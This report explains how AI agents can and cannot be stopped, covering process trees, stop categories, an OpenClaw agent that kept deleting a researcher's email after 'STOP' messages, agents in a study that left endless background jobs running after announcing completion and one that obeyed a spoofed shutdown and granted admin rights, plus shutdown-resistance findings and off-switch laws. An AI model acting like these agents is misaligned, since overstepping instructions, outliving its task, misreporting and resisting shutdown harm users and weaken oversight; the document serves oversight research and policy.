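An agent combines a model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out the actions requested in the text. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that if a model writes a request to send an email, nothing happens until the program with access to the mail account acts on it. Ending that program or cutting off its access therefore stops the action, whatever the model produces.

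An agent may have already passed its work to another system by the time the user stops it. If an agent sends a mail server one request to delete 500 messages and the user kills the agent a moment later, the server can still finish the deletion. The user also can't recall most emails or payments that the agent has already sent.

Programs that the agent started (child processes) can also keep running after it stops. In the Details tab of Windows' Task Manager, "End task" ends one process, while "End process tree" also ends the processes it started. "End process tree" can still miss a process if the process that launched it has already exited. On Linux, stopping an agent that runs as a systemd service normally ends all of its child processes, but not a job that the agent handed to a separate scheduler.

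Some agents split a task among helper agents, called sub-agents, which may run in the background or on other computers. Stopping these often takes a separate command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current response, but the user has to press a different key combination twice to kill background sub-agents. Agents on different servers can work together through a protocol called A2A. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list and cancel the tasks on each server. The protocol guarantees only an attempt to cancel each task.

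Finished output may also be waiting in a queue. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that change course partway through a task. The system withdraws the old run's permission to publish before clearing up the remaining work. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through.

Stopping every part of an agent can still do harm, because a half-finished change may be worse than a finished one. If an agent is moving a program's files to a new folder, the program may work from either folder but fail when its files are split between them. Perez describes the same problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

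### Stopping after 400 of 1,000 files

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 photos from a laptop to an external drive, at two photos per second. It copies each photo, checks the copy and then deletes the original. After every 250 photos, it updates the catalogue that the user's photo app uses. The user presses stop when 400 photos have moved and the agent is copying the next one.

| Type of stop | Time until the agent is idle | Location of the photos | Remaining problem |
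|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | Almost none | 400 on the drive, 600 on the laptop, perhaps one incomplete copy | The catalogue has the wrong location for 150 photos |
| Stop at the next safe point | About 50 seconds | 500 on each | The collection is split, but the catalogue is correct |
| Stop with rollback | About 200 seconds | All 1,000 on the laptop | Photos that the user changed after the move may need attention |

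An immediate kill loses no photos in this example, because the agent deletes an original only after checking the copy. If it deleted the original first, the kill could lose a photo. The catalogue is out of date because the agent last updated it after photo 250.

The next safe point comes after photo 500, when the agent updates the catalogue again. The agent has to move another 100 photos to get there, which is fine if the user just needs the laptop back but adds 100 mistakes if it is moving the wrong photos. Smaller batches would shorten the wait. If the agent updated the catalogue after every photo, it could stop in about half a second, although the whole job would probably take longer.

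Rollback gives the tidiest result but takes the longest, and a worried user may think the agent has ignored the stop. It also requires a record of where each photo came from. If the user has edited a photo on the drive, moving it back might overwrite something or put the new version where the user doesn't expect it. Rollback can't finish if the user unplugs the drive.

An immediate kill and a rollback can also work together. If the agent logs each move before making it, a separate program can reverse the moves after the kill. Using a separate program is safer than asking an agent that has just made 400 mistakes to correct them. Databases recover from crashes in a similar way, using a log of changes.

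In software for building agents, "rollback" often means restoring only the agent's internal record. *Airlock* notes that LangGraph, a widely used toolkit, can return this record to an earlier point and run the later steps again. That does not bring back deleted files or unsend messages, and rerunning the steps could send the messages twice.

Stopping at the next safe point is probably the best default for an agent working on photos. Killing the agent immediately is usually better if it is deleting files or sending emails, because each further action may be irreversible.

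### Stop categories from machine safety

Engineers faced the same choice with machines long before AI agents existed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The standard does not cover AI agents, so the last column of the table is an analogy.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
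| 0 | The stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts | Kill every process and cut off access, with no cleanup |
| 1 | The machine uses power to come to a controlled stop, then loses it | Start nothing new, finish or undo the current step, save a record, then end the program and its access |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause, with the program still running and signed in |

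A category 1 stop can sometimes make a machine safe more quickly than a category 0 stop. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning after its power is cut, but a category 1 stop can keep the power on to brake it. Similarly, an agent partway through updating a device's built-in software may do less damage if it finishes the step than if it stops immediately.

A category 1 stop needs a time limit in case the program never finishes. systemd, for example, signals a service to exit, waits up to 90 seconds by default, and then kills it. A user watching an agent delete files would want a much shorter limit.

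*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for testing agents, has a useful definition of a proper pause for a category 2 stop. The agent holds or cancels its queued work, saves its place, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. It fails the test if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working.

IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. By that standard, a pause button alone would not be enough for an agent, because a paused agent keeps all its access and a fault could restart it. A stop in any of the three categories reaches only the "stopped" level of off unless the user also revokes the agent's credentials or disables it.

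### The OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue could not stop an OpenClaw agent from deleting her email. Yue is a director at Meta working on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. She described the incident on X on 23 February, and Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots.

Yue had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

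The agent then began running commands to move old emails to the trash. At 6:00 pm Yue messaged it from her phone to ask what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

Yue only managed to stop the agent with a category 0 stop on the Mac mini where it was running. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message to the agent, in which she said she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

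Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying it deleted the entire inbox. Hundreds is more plausible, since a command in the screenshot excluded recent emails and those on a list to keep. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

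#### Why the messages did not work

Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw did not treat them as commands. OpenClaw aborts a task if a message exactly matches a phrase on its list, and passes other messages to the model as ordinary conversation. A test version numbered 2026.2.24, the day after Yue's post, expanded the list to include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Since the list already existed, a shorter message such as "stop" may have worked.

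OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists all three of Yue's phrases, along with "halt", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, those are my tax emails" would go to the model as an ordinary message.

A message sent to the model may arrive too late to stop a task. By default, OpenClaw now adds new messages to the current task the next time it calls the model, so a command that is already running can finish first. In two other modes, OpenClaw holds new messages until the current task ends, so they cannot stop it. It is unclear from Yue's account which mode she was using.

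Even a message that arrives in time is only text in the model's input and can't force the agent to stop. Yue's original instruction, "Don't act until I tell you", had the same weakness because it was only part of the conversation. The program did not require her approval before running the delete command. Yue also said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one.

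Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a hard rule to show her its plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file is less likely to disappear during compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it. A more reliable safeguard would have been to give the agent permission to read email but not delete it until Yue had approved a list.

Yue might also have been able to use her phone to stop the deletions, by removing the agent's access in her Google account. The program would have kept running, but Gmail would have rejected its requests once the revocation took effect.

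#### Stopping OpenClaw now

OpenClaw's "/stop" command now ends the work in the current chat, beyond just the current reply, clears the queue and cancels active sub-agents, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. It also reports how many sub-agents stopped and how many did not. Another OpenClaw cancel command leaves sub-agents running unless it specifies a particular task.

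Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a further step. The instructions tell users to ask the agent to end these programs, which is a poor option if the agent is causing the problem. A user at the computer can end them through the operating system instead.

Killing OpenClaw's processes, as Yue did, may no longer stop a task that uses sub-agents. When OpenClaw's gateway restarts, it automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, even if someone killed them. The gateway can run as a service that the operating system restarts within seconds, so a user could kill every process and see the same task continue without sending another message.

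To avoid this, the user can send "/stop" first, then stop the gateway's service and end any remaining processes. If "/stop" fails, stopping the service is more urgent than looking for individual sub-agents. OpenClaw does not resume a sub-agent once its recovery window of at least two hours has passed.

Automatic recovery makes sense after a power cut or a crash, when the user probably wants the work to continue. But OpenClaw can't always distinguish a crash from a deliberate kill, so a user who wants to end the task has to cancel it as well as kill the process.

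### Requests that turned into permanent jobs

An agent can also leave work running after it reports that a task is complete. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines with email, a chat service and unrestricted command-line access. In one set of four tests, someone other than the agents' owner tried to get them into endless loops.

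In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash found one file, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether that file was out of date. Ash created two background scripts that ran in infinite loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill. It then offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

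In the third test, Ash and another agent, Flux, exchanged information about their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.

The fourth test lasted much longer. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. After at least nine days, they were still exchanging messages and had used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Flux also created a scheduled job with no end date to keep checking for messages from Ash.

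60,000 tokens is a small amount, roughly the length of a short novel. The loops were also partly due to the requests, since monitoring a file and always asking another question are open-ended instructions, and the researchers designed the tests to cause loops. Still, the tests show that an agent can turn a brief chat request into software that runs indefinitely. Agents could avoid much of this by giving every background job an expiry date and listing active jobs when they report a task complete.

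Stopping the agent would not necessarily have stopped these jobs. Background scripts can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, although restarting the machine normally ends them. A scheduled job can start again after a restart, so the owner has to delete it.

The study also includes two mistaken stops. Before the formal tests, an owner saw agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down, not realizing that a person had been prompting them every few messages. In the second case, which Perez also describes, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave the stranger administrative privileges. A stop command therefore needs some check on who sent it, and it should never delete data or transfer control.

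### Stop controls on paper and in tests

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they could work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. For some business products, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use.

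The Index used only public information, so it may have missed stop buttons that are not publicly documented. Its researchers did not test the controls, so some documented buttons may not work well. The researchers asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested stop controls in six toolkits for building agents: two versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan used simple programs in place of AI models, so an agent's failure to follow instructions could not affect the results, and recorded whether any action took effect after a pause, cancellation or time limit.

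Five of the six toolkits can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back that action but not another running alongside it. For example, an agent might ask for permission to refund a customer while emailing the customer to say the refund is on its way. If the approver refuses the refund, the email has already gone out. The sixth toolkit, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after the action.

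All six toolkits also had at least one setup in which an action took effect after the program had reported a cancellation. In Python, some actions stopped properly, but the same actions did not stop when they ran on a separate thread. A user pressing "cancel" could not tell which way the agent was running the action.

The approval problem also occurred with real AI models. In tests with LangGraph, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks to make this possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw usually had no effect. Khan examined only open-source toolkits, so the results may not apply to assistants built into operating systems.

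### Putting the stop outside the agent

In experiments, some models also act against their own shutdown or restriction. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in 26.4% of test episodes across 15 models. The design of a stop must therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also calls for steps between slowing an agent down and ending it. Whoever controls the environment the agent works in should be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. For an agent built into an operating system, that could include the operating system's maker.

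Khan built one such control, a separate program called SoundGate that must approve every action before it takes effect. After a cancellation, SoundGate rejects the agent's remaining requests even if part of the agent is still running. It blocked all the failures in Khan's tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. But it can't stop actions that don't go through it, such as those an agent takes when it can reach a mail server or a folder directly.

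### Pausing and tracing agents on Windows

Windows has some of what is needed to stop an agent from outside it. Because agents have their own accounts, an administrator could in principle end every process under an agent's account without closing the user's own programs. That would be more thorough than closing the Copilot window, and it would also end a script still running after the agent had stopped, as long as the script ran under the same account.

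Taking over from an agent in its workspace resembles a category 2 stop, because the session stays open and the agent keeps its access. Microsoft has also demonstrated taskbar icons that display an agent's progress when the user points at them. These could help a user notice a mistake early, but they are little use to someone away from the PC, as Yue was.

Users can also withdraw an agent's access to files, which should keep it from opening more of them. But Windows generally checks permission when a program opens a file, not each time the program writes to it, so an agent may be able to finish changing a file it already has open. Withdrawing access also does not undo earlier changes.

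Microsoft gives each agent an Agent ID so that anyone reading the logs can tell its actions from the user's. Every request to a connector in Windows' registry of connectors must pass through a proxy, a program that checks permissions and records each interaction. The proxy would therefore also be a natural place to block requests after a stop, but this would not stop an agent from clicking through an ordinary app in the workspace.

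A log of requests may not be enough to repair the damage. An administrator needs to know where each file came from to return 400 files to their original folders, and needs a copy of the earlier version to undo an edit. Backups and file history are therefore still necessary, and the agent should not be able to delete them.

Before trusting an agent with real files, a user can test its stop control by having it rename 200 copies of unimportant files, stopping it partway through and counting the files that change afterwards. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a similar measure, counting the commands an agent runs after receiving a halt during a server check. Repeating the test from a phone is worthwhile if the user expects to stop the agent that way.

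## What does the law require of an off-switch?

Very few laws require built-in assistants to have an off-switch that the computer's owner can use. Most rules about stopping AI concern dangerous systems and give the power to stop them to a company, its trained staff or a public authority. People who simply don't want an assistant have to rely mainly on competition and data protection law, which apply to assistants because they cover apps and personal data in general.

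### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to build this in. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has to assign the overseers. Someone who uses an assistant privately is not a deployer.

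Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Regulators can have a risky system withdrawn or recalled, but have no power over the stop button. Deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. However, the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to discover such a risk.

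### Is a desktop assistant high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or because it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, grading exams and assessing credit.

An assistant that renames files and drafts emails fits neither description. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that safety components do not include systems used solely for convenience, user assistance or automation unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

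Whether Annex III applies is less clear-cut because it depends on what people use the assistant for. Hiring is on the list, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in a listed area is high-risk. If an employer's desktop assistant only converts CVs into a common format, it might fall outside the rules, but one that ranks job applicants probably would not.

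The employer might then have to give its staff a stop button for a model that runs on Microsoft's servers. A company that changes a general assistant's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider has to cooperate, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed in this way. Perez criticises this transfer because it can move the duty to the party less able to stop the system.

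None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Omnibus postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A frequently updated assistant could lose that exemption fairly soon, though not every update counts as a significant change.

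### The right to uninstall, and its exception

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is more useful to someone who wants to remove an assistant. It applies to very large platform companies, called gatekeepers. The main rule, Article 6(3), requires a gatekeeper to let users "easily un-install" any software application on its operating system, as quoted in ARTICLE 19's *Submission on DMA compliance Google* (2025). The European Commission has designated Windows, Android, iOS and iPadOS under the DMA, but not macOS, so Mac owners do not have this right.

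A gatekeeper may block an app's removal only if the app is essential for the operating system or the device to work and it is technically impossible for other companies to offer the app separately.

The European Union defines a software application broadly, as "any digital product or service that runs on an operating system". That clearly includes the Copilot and Gemini apps. Microsoft would struggle to use the exception for Copilot, since Windows works without it and other companies sell assistants. The underlying components are harder to classify, because Microsoft could argue that the Windows AI Fabric Service or the Settings agent is part of Windows rather than an application running on it. Google could argue the same about AICore on Android.

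The word "easily" is also in dispute. ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation, asked the Commission in July 2025 to open proceedings on whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, complies with Article 6(3). By December, according to the Reuters journalist Foo, six groups were making the complaint, saying Alphabet had designed Android to hide the option to disable its preinstalled apps.

Even an obvious Disable button might not be enough, because it only brings a system app to the level "disabled", while Article 6(3) requires the level "removed" unless the exception applies.

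Article 6(3) does not mention updates that bring an app back. The DMA's general ban on circumventing its rules might apply to a gatekeeper that keeps reinstalling an app users have removed. That argument would be weaker if the update installed a different app with a similar name, as happened with Microsoft's two Copilot apps.

### What is different for Windows users in Europe

Microsoft's changes apply throughout the European Economic Area (EEA). *Previewing changes in Windows to comply with the Digital Markets Act* (Microsoft, 2023) announced the first of them, which let users there uninstall the Edge browser and Bing web search. Microsoft planned to deliver these changes to every PC in the EEA by early April 2024. When it announced them, Copilot was still in preview and Microsoft did not yet offer it in the EEA.

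More changes followed in 2025. heise online's *Windows 10 and 11* reported that Edge would stop pestering people who had chosen another default browser. According to Microsoft's announcement, reproduced in MalwareTips' *Updates to Windows for the Digital Markets Act*, most other Microsoft apps would also stop asking users to reinstall Edge after removing it. On 28 August, Microsoft's *Updates to Windows for the Digital Markets Act* (2025) added that Microsoft was starting to let users in the EEA uninstall the Microsoft Store.

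These changes affect AI mainly through Edge, which has its own Copilot button. Users elsewhere have to hide the button with a setting or policy, but users in the EEA can remove the whole browser. Organisations registered in the EEA are also exempt from the automatic installation of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Otherwise, European users have much the same AI controls as everyone else. The DMA changes did not add a master switch for AI in Windows, and Pro users in the EU have no more policies for agents than those in the US.

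Moving to Europe does not give an existing PC these options, because Windows uses the region the owner chose during setup. Changing that region for this purpose requires resetting the PC.

### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers what an assistant does with personal data. Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act.

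In joint guidance, European data protection authorities interpret this rule to mean that if a person can consent with one click or swipe, withdrawing consent has to be equally easy in practice. That would be a problem for an assistant that starts collecting data after one tap on "Continue" but makes users search several settings pages to stop the collection.

The rule applies only if the company relies on consent. The GDPR also allows companies to use data because they need it to fulfil a contract or have a "legitimate interest" in it. The user can object to use based on legitimate interest, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. So two switches that look the same can have different legal effects, depending on the reason the company gives in its privacy policy.

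Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. If the user asks, the company generally has to delete data it collected on the basis of consent, unless it has another legal reason to keep it. Article 7(3) does not require a company to uninstall anything, and it may largely not apply to an assistant that works entirely on the laptop and sends no data to its maker.

### Two cases about bundled assistants

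Regulators in Australia and Italy acted against bundled assistants in 2025, but neither case was about a missing off-switch.

In October 2025 Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 subscriptions for home users. The price of an annual Personal plan had risen by 45%. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price, but according to the ACCC customers could find it only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to customers who switched.

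The ACCC brought the case under consumer law, which bans misleading statements. That law can require a company to honestly describe the plans it sells, but it doesn't require the company to offer one without an assistant.

Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta in July 2025 on suspicion that it was abusing its dominant position by adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp without users asking for it. In December the authority ordered Meta to suspend, while the investigation continued, terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

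That order protected Meta's competitors and may have given users a wider choice of assistants, but it did not let users remove Meta AI. Competition law can give users a way to uninstall software, as the DMA has, but its usual remedy is to let more companies compete.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in the version that Perez reproduces, allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service if the agency considers it necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must then comply unless it has good cause not to.

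The Act is weaker on preparation. The science and ICT minister may publish minimum safety measures, including for emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. Perez doubts that the system would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop violating it, but only after an investigation. It does not add a power to halt a running system. An assistant that sorts photos badly would not meet either law's conditions for a stop.

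### Perez's four questions

*The Law of Stop*, the October 2026 version of Perez's study, argues that a stop button is useful only with rules and institutions behind it. Perez divides the problem into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what someone can stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop the system, and who can object.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence justifies a stop.
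- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in that decision.

An escalator is the simplest example, since anyone may press its red button and the danger is usually obvious. Even so, when a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

Chemical plants are harder to stop because operators have to shut them down in the right order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. Perez considers AI agents the hardest case because several companies may control different parts of an agent, and the agent may work against the stop.

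#### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

Perez tested these ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213.

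| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the system | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

No stop occurred in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Perez coded 632 of these as cases where a stop was possible but some necessary part was missing. The missing part was legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. In the other 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not.

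The 80% figure does not measure how often off-switches fail. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one hit a small child, but the incident counts as having no stop. The database also contains mostly cases in which something went wrong. If a user notices a mistake and stops an agent in time, nobody is likely to report it.

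#### How reliable the coding is

In 80% of the retained incidents, the two models chose the same answer about what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. After correction for chance, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez settled some disagreements personally and used fixed rules for the rest. In unclear cases, the final rule was to favour the answer that weakened Perez's argument.

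The models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Perez reviewed 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and found that five needed changing.

The finding that most gaps were legal also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. The coding rules treated these as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms cannot reliably detect such content would call many of those cases technical.

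A stop was possible but incomplete in 35 incidents involving agentic systems, and in 30 of those the missing part was technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the data offers little direct evidence about assistants on laptops. Perez argues more broadly that a right to stop a system is useless if nobody has built the means to stop it, and this applies to laptop assistants too.

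#### Forty sets of rules, seven with a binding stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible:

- the EU AI Act;
- Korea's two framework laws;
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence;
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI and its 2026 rules on human-like AI services;
- California's AI Transparency Act.

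Of these, only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others mainly provide for stopping a service or withdrawing someone's right to use the system. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content.

Seven out of 40 is low partly because 13 of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots that deal with the same problem. Another nine are technical standards or company commitments, which generally have no legal force of their own. But none of the laws that do require a stop fully explains how to coordinate it, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

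Perez proposes requiring every company that controls part of an agent to maintain a way to stop it. In an emergency, a public authority could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to act, but the order would expire unless the authority justified renewing it. Independent evaluators would have a right to inspect the evidence, and operators would need a backup in case the stop failed.

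### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the sponsors' text of 13 July, covers a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also have offered the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year to be covered. A large assistant such as Copilot could meet these conditions, but a small AI model that runs only on a laptop probably would not.

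Companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill has four kinds of covered incident, all outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
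- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires a minimum amount of harm. The bill also doesn't specify who can give a "lawful instruction", so it is unclear whether an agent that sabotaged its user's attempt to shut it down would qualify. The loss-of-control definition, read literally, could include fairly minor mistakes, though any order would have to be proportionate.

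A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill is not law. In early October Perez reported that it was with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

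### Stopping a system and declining a product

Perez's four questions also show why these laws do so little for someone who just wants an assistant removed. Stopping a dangerous system that millions of people use requires someone with authority, good evidence and a way to settle disagreements. A laptop's owner already has the authority to remove an assistant from it and doesn't need a reason, so the remaining question is the technical one of whether the vendor has provided a switch that works.

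China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services are unusual in requiring both kinds of stop. Providers must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat, and they must also stop promptly when a user asks to leave. Perez does not count the second duty because the service keeps running for everyone else, though that makes no difference to the person who wants to leave.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they have to show | Strongest result for a built-in assistant |
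|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e), from December 2027 at the earliest | An overseer in an organisation | The Act sets no test | Stopped, if the assistant is high-risk |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of a central government agency | A need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Stopped |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if it passes | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Stopped, or revoked for some or all users |
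| China's exit rule | A user of a human-like AI service | Nothing | Stopped for that user |
| DMA, Article 6(3) | A user of a gatekeeper's operating system | Nothing | Removed |
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | A person who gave consent | Nothing | An end to the data use that relied on consent, and possibly erased |

No rule in the table expressly entitles users to the "barred from return" level. A European who wants to remove an assistant can use the DMA's right to uninstall it and the GDPR's rights over data, but may have to exercise both again when a new version arrives.

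The AI Kill Switch Act would also require the government to use an audit, an inspection or data from the system to check that a company had obeyed a shutdown order. Someone who uninstalls an assistant or withdraws consent gets no such check automatically. They can complain to a regulator, but they would first need reason to suspect that the assistant was still running or that the company was still using their data.

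## How could anyone verify that an agent is off?

Someone who switches off an assistant usually has to rely on the vendor's description of what the switch does. Disablement is verifiable if someone other than the vendor can confirm that the assistant is off, and can check again after each update. This definition, and the test and minimum specification below, are proposals based on the failures described in earlier sections. No vendor or standards body has adopted them.

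### What a claim of "off" has to specify

"Copilot is off" is too vague to test, since it could be true of the app and false of a scheduled task or a cloud account. A claim that an outsider can test needs five details:

- which components it covers, including any on the vendor's servers;
- which level of off each component reaches;
- how long that lasts;
- which updates it survives;
- who can check it, and with what access.

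For example, Microsoft could claim that if a user uninstalls the Copilot app on Windows 11 version 25H2, no update to Windows, Office or Edge will reinstall it for that user within 12 months, and that anyone can confirm this from the list of installed apps. This hypothetical claim doesn't cover the Copilot account, the local models or the PC's other users. But it is much easier to disprove than a promise to put users "in control", because a single reinstalled copy would be enough.

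### Mistakes and deception

The right test depends on whether the vendor might be mistaken or lying. An honest vendor can forget that a second installer exists or release an update that resets a setting. The operating system's own tools can usually find such faults because nobody has tried to hide them.

A vendor that wanted to keep an agent running in secret could make those tools leave it out. Task Manager comes from Microsoft and Activity Monitor from Apple, the same companies whose agents a tester would be looking for. The tester would have to work from outside the system, by capturing traffic on a separate router and by starting the computer from another operating system to read its disk. (If the disk is encrypted, the owner needs the recovery key.)

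A dishonest vendor could also write software that recognises a test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Testers can make this harder by buying ordinary PCs from shops, using them normally and keeping the test dates secret.

Most of the cases in earlier sections look like faults, or like changes that the vendor announced where few users would see them. The test below is mainly designed to find such problems. None of the cases shows a vendor secretly running an agent after promising that it was off.

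### A test that an outsider could run

The tester needs two identical PCs, a new account with the vendor and a router that records traffic. The tester leaves the assistant on throughout the test on one PC, for comparison. The steps are for Windows, but most also work on a Mac.

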